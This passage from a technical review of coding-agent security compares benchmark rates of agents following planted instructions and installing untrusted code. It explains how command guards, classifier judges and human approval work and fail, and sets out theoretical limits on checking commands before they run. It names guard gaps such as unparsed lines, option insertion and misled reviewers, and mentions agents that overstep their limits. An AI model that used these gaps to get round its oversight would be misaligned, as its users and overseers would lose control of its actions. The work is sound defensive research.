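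|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 54.5 | 68.8 | 52.0 | 62.2 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 77.3 | 100.0 | 84.0 | 79.3 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 4.5 | 25.0 | 28.0 | 15.7 |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.8 | 100.0 | 96.0 | 77.9 |
| Claude, Opus 4.6 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 15.3 |
| Claude, Sonnet 4.5 | 31.8 | 81.2 | 44.0 | 56.0 |
| OpenClaw, Opus 4.6 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 0.0 | 29.3 |
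| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 54.5 | 68.8 | 24.0 | 65.3 |

The percentages imply only 22 tasks for installation, 16 for `eval` and 25 for aliases, so a single task changes a rate by four to six points. The average gives every category equal weight, although one appears to have only two tasks and another 28. GPT-OSS-120B also looks safer than it is because it often failed to carry out the planted instructions correctly.

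When the user was hostile, agents' behaviour depended heavily on whether the requested action looked dangerous. GPT-5.4 installed untrusted code in 78.3 per cent of tasks when the user asked for it outright, and refining the request didn't change that figure. Plain requests for a destructive alias failed against almost every agent, but refined ones worked on GPT-5.4 half the time. Installing something from a website is part of normal development work, so a model has less reason to refuse. Feng and colleagues found the same difficulty with dependencies.

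Rates also depend on the harness, so a model's rate is not very informative unless the harness is named. GPT-5.2 complied with an average of 27.5 per cent of plain harmful requests in OpenAI's framework but only 0.6 per cent in OpenClaw. In V3AST-Bench, GLM-5.3's rate was 28.4 per cent in Mini-SWE-agent and 77.0 per cent in Codex.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

These studies count different things, so an average rate of insecure actions across them would have no clear meaning.

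| Study | What the rate counts | Planted danger? | Who or what decides | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kozak and colleagues | Trajectories with at least one insecure step | No | A language model | 21% |
| Kozak and colleagues | Individual steps | No | A language model | 1.8% |
| Do and colleagues | Runs with an unneeded change to the environment | No | A language model | Up to 53% |
| Sakib and colleagues | Pull requests with a smell in the sensitive files examined | No | Two language models | 38.9% |
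| Feng and colleagues | Tasks with harm in any of four runs, if the agent passes the twin | Yes | A program | 18.7–97.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, coding tasks | Planted attacks that succeed, averaged over categories | Yes | A program | 7.9–79.3% |

The choice of unit can change which model looks safest. In the data from Kozak and colleagues, GPT-4.1 has the lowest rate per step and GPT-4o the lowest per trajectory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the highest rate per step, at 3.1 per cent, but Claude 4 Sonnet has the highest per trajectory. Claude 4 Sonnet had more chances to act insecurely because it took about 42 steps per task, compared with about 15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

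A reader cannot calculate one rate from the other. The average trajectory had about 27 steps. If each step had an independent 1.83 per cent chance of being insecure, the share of trajectories of that length with at least one insecure step would be 1 − (1 − 0.0183)^27, or about 39 per cent. The observed share is 21 per cent because insecure steps cluster, with 228 of them in the 94 affected trajectories. The per-step rate is more useful for a command guard, which checks one command at a time, while a user who wants to know how likely a session is to leave something exposed needs the per-trajectory rate.

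Measured rates also rise when the unit assessed is larger or agents make repeated attempts. Sakib and colleagues flagged 53.6 per cent of pull requests with 1,000 or more lines, against 38.9 per cent overall. In V3AST-Bench, the rate across all agents tested averaged 46.0 per cent for a single run and 55.0 per cent when any of four runs could count.

Results for the same model can vary widely even between two tests with planted dangers. GPT-5.5 caused harm on 64 to 70 per cent of V3AST-Bench tasks, depending on the harness, but only 7.9 per cent of the planted coding attacks that Chen and colleagues replayed in OpenClaw succeeded against it. The harnesses differ, and V3AST-Bench allows four runs and includes requests from the user. The replayed attacks had also been tuned against another model, so the low rate may partly reflect poor transfer. Attacks tuned against GPT-5.5 might succeed more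 often.

The largest difference is between tests that plant a danger and studies that don't. A planted test estimates the chance of harm once the agent has met the danger. To get a rate for everyday work, one would have to multiply that by the chance of meeting the danger. If one project in 10,000 contained a trap, and an agent fell for it 20 per cent of the time, the trap would cause harm in one project in 50,000. If attackers planted traps in the packages that everyone installs, the same agent would fall for them daily. None of these studies measures how often agents meet such traps in ordinary use.

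## How command guards are built

Feng and colleagues switched off the approval checks in Claude Code and Codex, which left the models mostly to their own judgement. In ordinary use, a command guard checks each proposed command before it runs. The simplest guards compare the command's text with a pattern. More elaborate ones identify which programs the command would start, apply rules to every tool the agent uses, or ask a second model or a person to decide. Most products combine several of these designs.

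One harmless command is enough to show how they differ:

```
grep -rn "TODO" src > todo.txt
```

Here `grep` searches every file in the `src` folder for "TODO", a word programmers leave beside unfinished work, and the shell saves the matching lines in `todo.txt`. The search only reads files, but the `>` creates `todo.txt` or replaces its contents. A good guard would allow this command without interrupting anyone, but would block it if the output went to an important file.

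### Patterns in the text

A pattern guard treats the command as a string of characters. The pattern `grep *`, in which the asterisk stands for any text, allows the example because the asterisk also matches `> todo.txt`, as it would with any other file name. A stricter rule that refuses every command containing `>` would block the example, but it would also block `grep "a > b" notes.txt`, where the `>` is inside quotation marks and doesn't write to a file.

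The comparison takes almost no time, but a small change to a pattern can change which commands it covers. In Claude Code, the rule `ls *` covers `ls` with or without arguments. Without the space, `ls*` also covers `lsof`, a different program that lists open files. Claude Code shows a warning at startup if an allow rule has an asterisk before the subcommand (the `log` in `git log`), because the asterisk also covers options that can make Git start another program. Anthropic says that patterns meant to restrict a command's arguments, such as the address `curl` may contact, are fragile because the same request can be written in many ways.

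### Lists of commands

Other guards compare words instead of characters. In Codex, a rule contains a list such as `["gh", "pr", "view"]`, which matches any command that begins with those three words. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, the rule does not match if an option comes between `pr` and `view`. If the rule allows a command, such a mismatch leads at worst to an unnecessary prompt for the user, but a rule that forbids a command has no effect when it fails to match.

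A plain allowlist that includes `grep` permits the example because it checks only the first word. A denylist of `rm` and `sudo` also permits it, because neither word appears. When the agent proposes a program that neither list names, the allowlist escalates it and the denylist lets it run. An allowlist therefore tends to cause more interruptions, and a denylist tends to miss more commands. In *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) argue that neither kind is secure because agents find other ways to do what a rule forbids, whether or not they mean any harm.

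A program's name also does not reliably show what it will do. Claude Code has a built-in list of read-only commands that normally run without a prompt, including `grep` and `find`. But `find` can delete files or start programs, so Claude Code checks its options, and even a user's rule for `find *` does not approve those uses. The same applies to `watch`, which runs another command repeatedly. In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) counts 15 such checks for individual programs in Mistral Vibe, another coding agent. Someone has to write each check by hand and update it as the program gains new options.

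### Parsers

A parser breaks the line into its parts, much as the shell will later. For the example, it would return the command `grep` with its three arguments, and a redirection to `todo.txt`. The guard can then decide separately whether `grep` may run and whether the agent may write that file.

Claude Code makes both decisions. It recognises `grep` as read-only, then checks `todo.txt` as if the agent were writing it with its editing tool. In Manual mode, where most file edits need approval, the user should expect a prompt unless a rule already allows the edit. If the line began with `cd app &&`, Claude Code might prompt because it cannot always tell which folder the file would end up in.

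Codex splits a line into separate commands only if it consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. The example contains a redirection, so Codex treats the whole line as a single call to Bash, and a rule that allows `grep` does not match it. With the usual settings for a version-controlled project, the example still runs without a prompt, because the sandbox permits writing in the project folder and the rules govern only what may run outside the sandbox. In a Codex rule, "allow" means that the command runs outside the sandbox without a prompt, so a user who allows a program to avoid a few prompts also removes the sandbox's limits from that program.

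Parsing matters most for lines with several commands. Claude Code runs `git status && npm test` without a prompt only if both parts are acceptable. A deny rule applies if any part matches, even inside a loop or a command substitution. Claude Code removes wrappers such as `timeout 30` before matching, so a rule for `npm test` also covers `timeout 30 npm test`. By design, setting an unfamiliar environment variable at the start of a line stops allow rules from matching but not deny rules. When a user permanently approves a line with several commands, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five, instead of one rule for the whole line.

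Li examined the November 2026 versions of eight coding agents. Five use tree-sitter, a widely used parsing library that turns code into a tree of its parts.

| Product | How it reads the command | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Roo Code | A library that splits shell text into words, plus rewriting | Lists of allowed and denied prefixes |
| Cline | Text patterns and word checks | A read-only guard in Plan mode, no allowlist in Act mode |
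| Continue | Its own hand-written parser | A built-in security classifier |
| OpenCode | tree-sitter | Wildcard rules that allow or deny |
| Gemini CLI | tree-sitter | Rules with priorities |
| Qwen Code | tree-sitter | A permission manager, with a check for command substitution |
| Mistral Vibe | tree-sitter | Prefix lists, checks for individual programs and a path check |
| Codex | tree-sitter | Prefix rules and a classifier for dangerous commands, with a sandbox |

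A guard can parse commands without a noticeable delay. Li's experimental guard, ShellPlan, took a median of 1.28 milliseconds per task. It is harder to ensure that the guard and the shell interpret a command the same way, because all eight products pass the approved text to a shell that parses it again.

### Lines that the parser cannot interpret

Shell syntax is so complicated that every parser sometimes fails, and the guard must then refuse the command, allow it or escalate it. Refusing is the safest choice for that one command, but it can block legitimate work, much of which involves loops and unusual quoting. The agent may be able to rewrite the command in a simpler form, which takes another call to the model, or it may get stuck. If the guard instead allows commands it can't parse, those commands get the least scrutiny, which gives attackers a good reason to write complicated ones.

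Claude Code asks the user for approval whenever it cannot fully parse a command, and always for commands longer than 10,000 characters. This lets the work continue, but the user has to judge the commands that the software could not interpret, which are often hard for people to read as well. It also adds prompts. If an agent ran 300 harmless commands in a session and the parser failed on 2 per cent of them, the user would have to answer six extra prompts.

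Codex judges a complicated command line as a whole instead of splitting it into single commands. OpenAI describes this as conservative behaviour, and for permissions it is, because a rule that allows a single command does not apply to the whole line. But rules that prohibit single commands do not apply either, so protection for those lines has to come from the sandbox and the approval policy.

### Rules that cover every tool

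An agent could do the same job without a shell, by calling its own search tool and then its file editor. A guard that only reads shell commands would miss those calls. Rule languages for agents therefore apply to tool calls in general, including the name of the tool and the values passed to it.

AgentSpec, which Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun introduced in 2025, is a research example. Each rule has a trigger, conditions to check and an enforcement action, which may stop the agent, ask the user, have the model re-examine its step or substitute a different step. A rule for the worked command might fire before any shell call, check whether the line writes outside the project, and ask the user if it does. Since `todo.txt` is inside the project, the command would run. The rule takes little time to run, but somebody has to think of it and write it. A condition like "writes outside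 the project" still needs a parser to find the file name.

Commercial agents use simpler versions of the same idea. In OpenCode's *Permissions*, each rule names an action, the resource it applies to and an effect. Claude Code's rules on editing files apply to its editing tools, to shell commands it recognises and to redirections, so a single rule against changing `todo.txt` would block both the editing tools and the example command. It would not block a Python script that opens the file itself. For more complicated conditions, a user can write a hook, a program that Claude Code runs before a tool call. The hook can block the call, force a permission prompt or skip the prompt.

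Rules like these are easy to get wrong without noticing. For instance, Claude Code accepts a rule that denies its Grep tool access to a particular folder but never applies it, because the restriction has to be written as a rule about reading. To help catch such mistakes, Codex lets a rule's author attach examples of commands that should and should not match, and checks them when it loads the rule.

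### Which rule wins

Several rules can match the same command. Suppose a user writes one rule that asks before every `git` command and another that allows `git status`. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so it asks about `git status`. Codex also applies the strictest matching rule. OpenCode applies the last matching rule, so `git status` runs without a prompt only if the allow rule comes second. Gemini CLI applies the matching rule with the highest priority, according to its documentation, Google's *Policy engine*.

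When the strictest rule wins, a badly placed rule usually causes extra prompts, which the user will notice. But a broad ban can't have exceptions. In Anthropic's example, a rule that denies every `aws` command also blocks harmless ones that another rule allows. Systems based on order or priority permit such exceptions, but moving one line can quietly turn a ban into a permission.

Who wrote a rule also matters, since a downloaded project may bring its own settings. Claude Code ignores a project's settings file if the file sets sessions to start in auto mode or in the mode that skips prompts. Codex loads a project's rules only after the user has marked the project as trusted. In Gemini CLI, an administrator's rules rank above the user's, which rank above the built-in ones, and Google warns that project-level policies currently have no effect. Docker warns in its documentation for running agents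 that an agent's author can set the agent to run every tool call without asking if the user has expressed no preference. A user's choice of mode also overrides any "ask" rules the author included.

### A second model as judge

A second model can take into account the user's current request, which written rules cannot. Two vendors now offer such a model in place of most approval prompts.

In Claude Code's auto mode, the user's rules apply first. Read-only actions and file edits inside the project then mostly pass without review, and nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to block it. The command in the worked example would probably pass without review, though Anthropic notes that the classifier can hold up read-only shell commands too. If the classifier reviewed the command, a search that saves its results inside the project would fit almost any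 coding request.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The explanations are left out because they might lead the classifier to approve a bad action, and the output because that is where an attacker's instructions would arrive. Without the explanations and output, the classifier cannot always determine where a value came from. If the agent cancels a job by its number, for example, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

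The classifier works in two stages to save time. A fast first stage outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks, a slower second stage reasons about the same input and can reverse the decision. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its limits, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

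| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overreach missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces mistaken blocks from about 850 in 10,000 to about 40, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The 17 per cent miss rate represents about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could be a good deal higher or lower. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but allowed the action on weak evidence of consent. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history of a shared branch.

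OpenAI's version, Auto-review, examines far fewer actions because it only considers requests to go beyond the sandbox (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). In an illustrative internal OpenAI snapshot, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The command in the worked example would normally be among them. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of those refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

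Each review requires a model call before the action can run, and sometimes the model returns no usable answer. Codex does not run the action if the reviewer fails or takes too long, and Claude Code denies the action if the server returns no verdict.

Vyskočil and colleagues object that someone who can trick one agent into a malicious action may be able to trick two. Trębacz and colleagues partly confirm this, because their testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and the researchers do not expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees. The objection applies less strongly to Anthropic's design, because a README that misled the agent never reaches the classifier directly. However, if a user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes only while that message remains in the conversation, and the message can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends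 a deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

### Approval by a person

A user may know things that no rule or model has access to, such as that `todo.txt` already contains three weeks of handwritten notes. To apply that knowledge to the example command, the user has to notice the `>`, remember the file and realise that the command would replace it. This takes a few seconds if they are at the screen, but the agent may wait an hour if they are away.

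Vyskočil and colleagues accept that approving every command works if the user checks each one. But they think it reduces an agent to something like a chatbot, and they expect most developers to eventually give in to "allow all". This is their opinion, but Anthropic has published some figures.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. The company's earlier figure was 93 per cent. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if one prompt in a hundred were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99 per cent. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 per cent of Claude Code's proposed plans, but people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger.

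The company got more informative results from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

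These results call for caution because Anthropic ran the study to justify a change to its own product, and the testers had nothing to lose. Developers with their own files at stake may read more carefully. Each tester also encountered only one planted command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Even so, developers would have to be several times as attentive as these testers to match the classifier.

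Auto mode's classifier would also have blocked all but six of the commands that the testers refused. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of sessions in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task.

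### Why frequent prompts weaken approval

The figures from Trębacz and colleagues suggest why attention fades. With manual approval, all 720 requests to leave the sandbox would have interrupted the user. If the reviewer was right to refuse seven of them, the user would have had to read about a hundred harmless requests for each one worth stopping. Clicking "yes" always gets the work moving again, and reading carefully almost never changes the outcome. A false alarm therefore takes a few seconds to dismiss and also makes the user a little less likely to read the next prompt properly.

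Many users also try to avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. It says that 5 per cent allow any shell command and another 43 per cent have rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as permissive because an interpreter runs whatever code it receives. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips all prompts. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file allowed the agent to start a second copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

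A guard that asks too often can be weaker than one that asks less, because users add very broad allow rules to avoid the prompts. To limit this risk, Claude Code suspends those rules while auto mode is on but keeps narrow ones, such as a rule for `npm test`.

### Default modes, and runs with nobody present

Most people probably never change the settings, so the default matters a lot. Claude Code used to start in Manual mode. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for its subscribers, and from version 2.1.283 it is the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

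Codex usually starts with permission to edit files and run commands in the project folder, and asks before it goes further. If the folder is not under version control, which makes changes harder to undo, Codex recommends read-only access. Under its stricter `untrusted` policy, only read operations that it classifies as safe run without a prompt. The command in the worked example writes a file, so it would presumably need approval under this policy.

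When an agent runs overnight on a server, nobody can answer a prompt. The guard must then either refuse or allow any command that would normally trigger one, and products differ in which they do.

| Product | Which rule wins | Usual start with a user present | With nobody present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Deny, then ask, then allow | Auto mode | Manual mode, and calls that need approval fail |
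| Codex | The strictest | Works in the project folder, asks to go beyond it | Can run without prompts, within the chosen sandbox |
| Gemini CLI | The highest priority | Built-in policies, unless the user or an administrator overrides them | "Ask" becomes "deny" |
| OpenCode | The last match | Asks if no rule matches | "Ask" becomes "allow" |

In Claude Code, the example command would probably fail overnight unless someone had added a rule allowing edits in that folder or provided another way to approve them. Codex would run the command if the sandbox allowed writing in the project. With read-only access and prompts turned off, Codex could search but not save the result.

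The last entry for OpenCode comes from Li, who also found that Continue allows shell commands by default when it runs without a user. If a team moves an "ask" rule from a developer's laptop to a server that runs unattended overnight, Gemini CLI will therefore block the commands the rule covers, while OpenCode will allow them.

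## What a check before execution cannot decide

Better guards would leave fewer commands in doubt, but they would always leave some. This is partly because of a theorem about programs in general, but more because a guard has to judge a command before it runs, with very little information.

### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, studied programs that list sets of whole numbers. One program might list the even numbers, and another might list nothing. He proved that if some of these sets have a property and others lack it, no general method can decide, for every such program, whether the set it lists has the property.

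A program can delete a folder without producing a result, so Rice's original wording does not quite cover harmful actions. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) therefore restates the theorem for the sequence of actions a program performs. The restated theorem covers only properties that depend solely on those actions, such as "ever deletes the user's files". It does not cover "contains the word `curl`", which is a property of the program's text that a guard can check.

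The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a checker could read any program's code, always finish, and correctly report whether the program would ever delete the user's files. For any program M, we could write a second program that simulates M without letting it change anything outside the simulation, and that deletes the user's files if and only if M finishes. Running the checker on the second program would therefore determine whether M ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine this for every M, so the checker cannot exist.

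Turing's argument also applies directly to the checker. A program can contain a copy of the checker, run it on the program's own code and do the opposite of what it predicts. The checker is wrong either way, because the program deletes the files if the checker reports "harmless" and does nothing if it reports "harmful".

Less contrived programs raise the same difficulty. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks each even number greater than 2 and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is short and easy to read, but it is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which has been an open question since the eighteenth century. Running it for a million steps reveals nothing wrong. A long enough run would reveal the forbidden action if the program ever took it, but no run of any length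 can show that it never will.

### Refusing what the guard cannot analyse

*The Two Boundaries* (2026) concludes from this that anyone who gives an agent a general-purpose programming language, and then tries to govern the agent by analysing its programs, is attempting what Rice proved impossible. That is true only if the analysis has to be right about every program. Rice added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions", and a guard can refuse any program that its methods do not cover.

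*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls a guardrail sound if it blocks every dangerous program and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones, and shows that no algorithm can be both. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a guardrail that blocks everything is sound and one that blocks nothing is complete. A useful guardrail has to fall between these extremes, and tests on labelled commands can measure how often it misses dangerous commands and how often it blocks safe ones.

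The same work shows that no finite denylist of programs can be sound, because there are infinitely many dangerous programs. A finite allowlist can be sound if every entry is safe. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), recommended denying access by default because a mistake in an allowlist usually blocks somebody's work and is soon noticed, while a mistake in a denylist lets something through and may go unnoticed for years.

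Linux offers a working example in eBPF, a system for loading small programs into the core of the operating system. Its verifier admits only programs that it can prove safe, so it rejects some that would have done no harm. Pérez-Acle tested a much cruder rule, which admits a program only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it, on every possible toy machine with three, four or five states. The rule never admitted an unsafe machine, but it admitted only 71.9 per cent of the safe three-state machines and 47.3 per cent of the safe five-state ones. These machines are simple enough to classify exactly, so a better rule could have admitted all the safe ones. Still, the results show how quickly the share of safe programs that a simple rule rejects can rise as programs grow.

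With a time limit, a checker can always determine what a program will do. If tests may run for at most ten minutes, it can run them for ten minutes and see. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right takes nearly the whole limit on some program. In the worst case, then, a perfect check in advance takes about as long as running the program in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden action.

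Most programs are far from the worst case. Among 2.2 million randomly generated programs, only 1.6 per cent were unsafe. For the longest programs, a trial of eight steps missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe ones, but trials of 128 steps or more missed none, whatever the program's length. Pérez-Acle left out programs whose behaviour could not be established. Random strings of instructions are a poor model of an npm package, and an attacker would not write at random, so these figures are weak evidence of how often real guards fail. They suggest, however, that Rice's theorem rarely explains why a guard got an ordinary command wrong.

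The theorem also applies when the judge is a language model. Any fast classifier must err or abstain on some program, but the program used in the proof contains a copy of the classifier, so it would be enormous if the classifier were a large language model. The misses Anthropic found in its own classifier had more ordinary causes, such as accepting weak evidence of the user's consent.

### The same two words on Monday and Tuesday

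The theorem assumes that the checker can read the program. When an agent proposes `npm test`, a guard that reads only the command doesn't have the code that the command will run.

Suppose the user permanently approves `npm test` after a harmless run. Later, while fixing an online shop's order form, the agent adds a line to a test file to empty the orders table before each test, so that every test starts from the same state. This is normal practice with a test database. But the user started the agent from a terminal whose environment contains the address of the live database. When the agent proposes `npm test`, the guard allows it because of the earlier approval, and the tests delete the customers' orders.

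A guard that decides from the text alone must give the same answer on both days, so it is wrong on Tuesday if it allows the command and wrong on Monday if it refuses. A more capable model or a faster computer would not help, because the guard's input would still be identical. The guard lacks the information it needs, whereas Pérez-Acle describes the obstacle in the theorem as "computational, not informational".

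The guard could also look up the test script in `package.json`, then read the test files, then the several hundred packages they load, and then the environment variables that determine which database the tests use. Each addition would let it catch more dangers but slow the check. By the end it would have to analyse a large general-purpose program, and Rice's theorem would apply after all.

It would be easier for the guard to detect changes without analyzing them. It could record hashes of `package.json` and the test files when the user approves the command, and prompt for approval again if any hash has changed. That would catch Tuesday's edit. But a coding agent may edit a test, run it and edit it again twenty times in an hour, so the user would face a prompt before nearly every run.

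The guard could also inspect the edit, though Claude Code's auto mode does not check most edits inside the project. A reviewer who read the new line would still need to know which database it would empty.

### A leak made of permitted steps

A guard that records earlier commands can enforce rules that no check of a single command can. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out the limits of this approach for any mechanism that watches the steps of a running system and stops it when the next step would break a policy. Such a mechanism can base its decision on the steps so far, but not on what the system will do later or might have done instead.

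Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce a policy only if it meets three conditions. Whether a run breaks the policy must depend on that run alone, not on other possible runs. A violation must be impossible to undo later, and it must occur within a finite number of steps. Such policies are called safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing must never happen. An example is "Never write outside the project folder". The rule "Every request eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because at any moment the answer might still come.

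Command guards usually block a step and let the agent try another, while Schneider's monitors stop the system altogether. Schneider considered letting the system try another step and found that this would not make any additional policies enforceable.

Suppose an agent is debugging a shop's payment form. It reads the project's `.env` file to find out which payment service the shop uses, and the guard permits this because agents may read project files. Twenty minutes later, the agent reports a bug to a library's maintainers and includes the shop's configuration, which contains the payment key. The guard permits this too, because agents may file bug reports. The two steps together publish the key, even though each is acceptable alone.

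One of Schneider's examples fits this case exactly. The monitor can stop the leak with a single bit of memory, because it has only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first and moves permanently to the second when the system reads a file. From then on, it blocks every attempt to send a message.

The rule is far too strict for a coding agent, which reads a file within its first minute and could not send anything afterward. A developer could limit the rule to `.env` and a few other sensitive files, but it would still block a bug report that did not mention the key, because the monitor records only that the agent read the file and is now trying to send something.

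Tuning cannot make the rule exact. The report reveals the key if a different key would have changed the report, so detecting a leak means comparing this run with runs that never took place. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent leaks actually enforce a stricter policy that also forbids some harmless runs. A check before execution cannot be exact in general either. Pérez-Acle shows that even with the full code and unlimited time, no procedure can confirm every leaking program, and none can confirm every program that does not leak.

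The stricter policy works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending. Schneider warns that some may lie "deep within the bowels of the target". A coding agent can send, for example, by pushing code, publishing a package or making a web request from inside a test.

A command guard is also limited because it treats each command as a single step. If a test reads `.env` and then contacts a server, the guard records only `npm test`, so the rule about sending after reading never applies. A monitor in the operating system would record the file access and the connection separately, and could refuse the connection. Schneider's theorem limits both monitors, but the operating-system monitor can enforce more of what the theorem allows because its steps are finer.

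Schneider also assumes that the system cannot tamper with the monitor. If an agent can edit the file that holds its guard's rules, the guard's guarantees hold only until the agent changes that file.

### The gap between checking and using

Even if a guard reads the right file, the file may change after the guard approves it and before the command runs. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. A program checks a condition, and something else changes it before the program acts on the result.

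Suppose the guard reads `deploy.sh`, finds nothing wrong and asks the user for approval. While the user is at lunch, a second agent working in the same folder updates the project and replaces `deploy.sh`. When the user returns and clicks "yes", the shell runs the new script, which the guard has not checked. A permanent approval can extend the time between the check and execution from an hour to months. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that remember the result of a check to save time, because the remembered result has to be updated whenever the authority changes.

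Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for this flaw in 66 office tasks, such as reading a calendar and then booking a meeting. Judging by hand, they found that in 56 of the tasks a later step relied on something that an earlier step had read and that could have changed since. This shows how common the pattern is, but not how often anyone could exploit it. For example, someone is unlikely to change a calendar in the two seconds between an agent's reading it and booking the meeting.

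The defences had mixed results. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor for risky pairs of tool calls detected 14 per cent of the vulnerable sequences the agent planned. Joining two calls into a single tool worked much better, reducing the average gap between them from 1.77 seconds to 0.08, because the model no longer had to run between the calls. With all the defences on, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 per cent.

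None of these tasks used a shell. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of research on the security of coding agents, found only two papers on this kind of flaw, the one that used these tasks and one on web browsers.

For a single script, the fix is fairly simple. The guard can copy the script to a place where only the guard can write, then check and run the copy. The copy cannot change after the check, but any other files it loads still can. `npm test` loads hundreds of files, so a complete fix would mean freezing the whole project between the check and the run.

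### The confused deputy

Sometimes the guard has the right information at the right time and still approves a harmful command, because the user is allowed to run it. Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's compiler had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

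Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to indicate which one it was using. He called it a confused deputy because it was acting for two masters. Checking file names would not have solved the problem. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, the billing file was not the only sensitive one, and its directory did not yet have a name when the programmers wrote that part of the compiler. Tymshare kept adding conditions to its rules for opening files, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

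An agent that reads a stranger's bug report is in much the same position. The stranger cannot open the user's private files, but the agent can, and a sentence in the report may lead it to do so. IBM's test of the GitHub assistant was an example. A guard that checks whether the user may run a command would allow this, because the user has permission, even though the stranger's text prompted the command.

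Hardy's remedy is a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user would have given the compiler a token for the output file, and could have given it one for the billing file only if the user already held that token. The compiler would have used a separate token to write its statistics.

This remedy only partly carries over to agents. A bug report is text and cannot contain a token for the user's files, but if the agent already holds one, the report may still lead the model to use it. Hardy's compiler could keep its tokens apart because its code fixed which one to use for each purpose. A language model makes that choice each time from one stream of text that includes the stranger's report. The program around the model therefore has to keep the tokens apart, for example by withholding the token for private files when the task is to read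 a public bug report.

### Checking every access, and granting less

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." A command guard checks one command, which, once approved, may lead to thousands of file accesses and dozens of connections. Only the operating system is in a position to check each of those.

The other principle, least privilege, holds that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. Unlike a command guard, it doesn't depend on predicting what a program will do. If the terminal in the Tuesday example had contained only the address of a test database, emptying the orders table would have done no harm, even if neither the guard nor the user had detected the new line.

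It is hard to work out what the job requires. Running tests needs a known folder and a test database, but "fix the checkout bug" might need almost anything, and the user often finds out what only when something fails. Operating systems also describe privileges coarsely. Schneider observes that they often force a policy to approximate what its author wants. For instance, an operating system can usually allow or block a connection to a package registry, but it cannot express a rule such as "may download packages but not publish them". Saltzer and Schroeder present their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

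### Which limits better engineering could remove

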